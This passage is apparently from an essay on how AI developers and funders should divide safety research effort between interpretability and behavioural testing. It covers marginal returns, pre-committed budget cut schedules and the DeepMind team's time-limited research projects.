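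For that estimate, funders should look at what the next researchers would add, which can differ a lot from the average so far. Suppose a company's first 50 interpretability researchers raised the share of flaws exposed by 10 percentage points, another 50 would raise it by 2, and 50 more in behavioural testing would raise it by 4. The next 50 should go to behavioural testing, even though interpretability has been a success. The Google DeepMind team bases its recommendation on the same kind of comparison. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants some of the field to continue with it, but thinks one more researcher would usually achieve more on problems with a measurable link to safety. It also says it finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on the ambitious version.

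A developer can use gradual change to avoid deciding at all, since each small cut looks harmless and each year of weak results looks like a reason to wait another year. One safeguard is to write the schedule in advance. With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, a developer might commit to moving a fifth of the interpretability budget elsewhere if P falls below the threshold and half if P falls below 50 per cent. Below 25 per cent, it would keep only a small exploratory team.

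The DeepMind team applies a similar rule to single projects. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that most research directions prove fruitless, so researchers need a way to recognize failures quickly. His team sets a time limit before it starts exploring and tries to involve an outsider when the time is up. If the researchers want to continue without a concrete test of their ideas, the team advises setting a second limit and extending only once. A developer could likewise allow one postponement of its decision date, for a reason it wrote down at the start.
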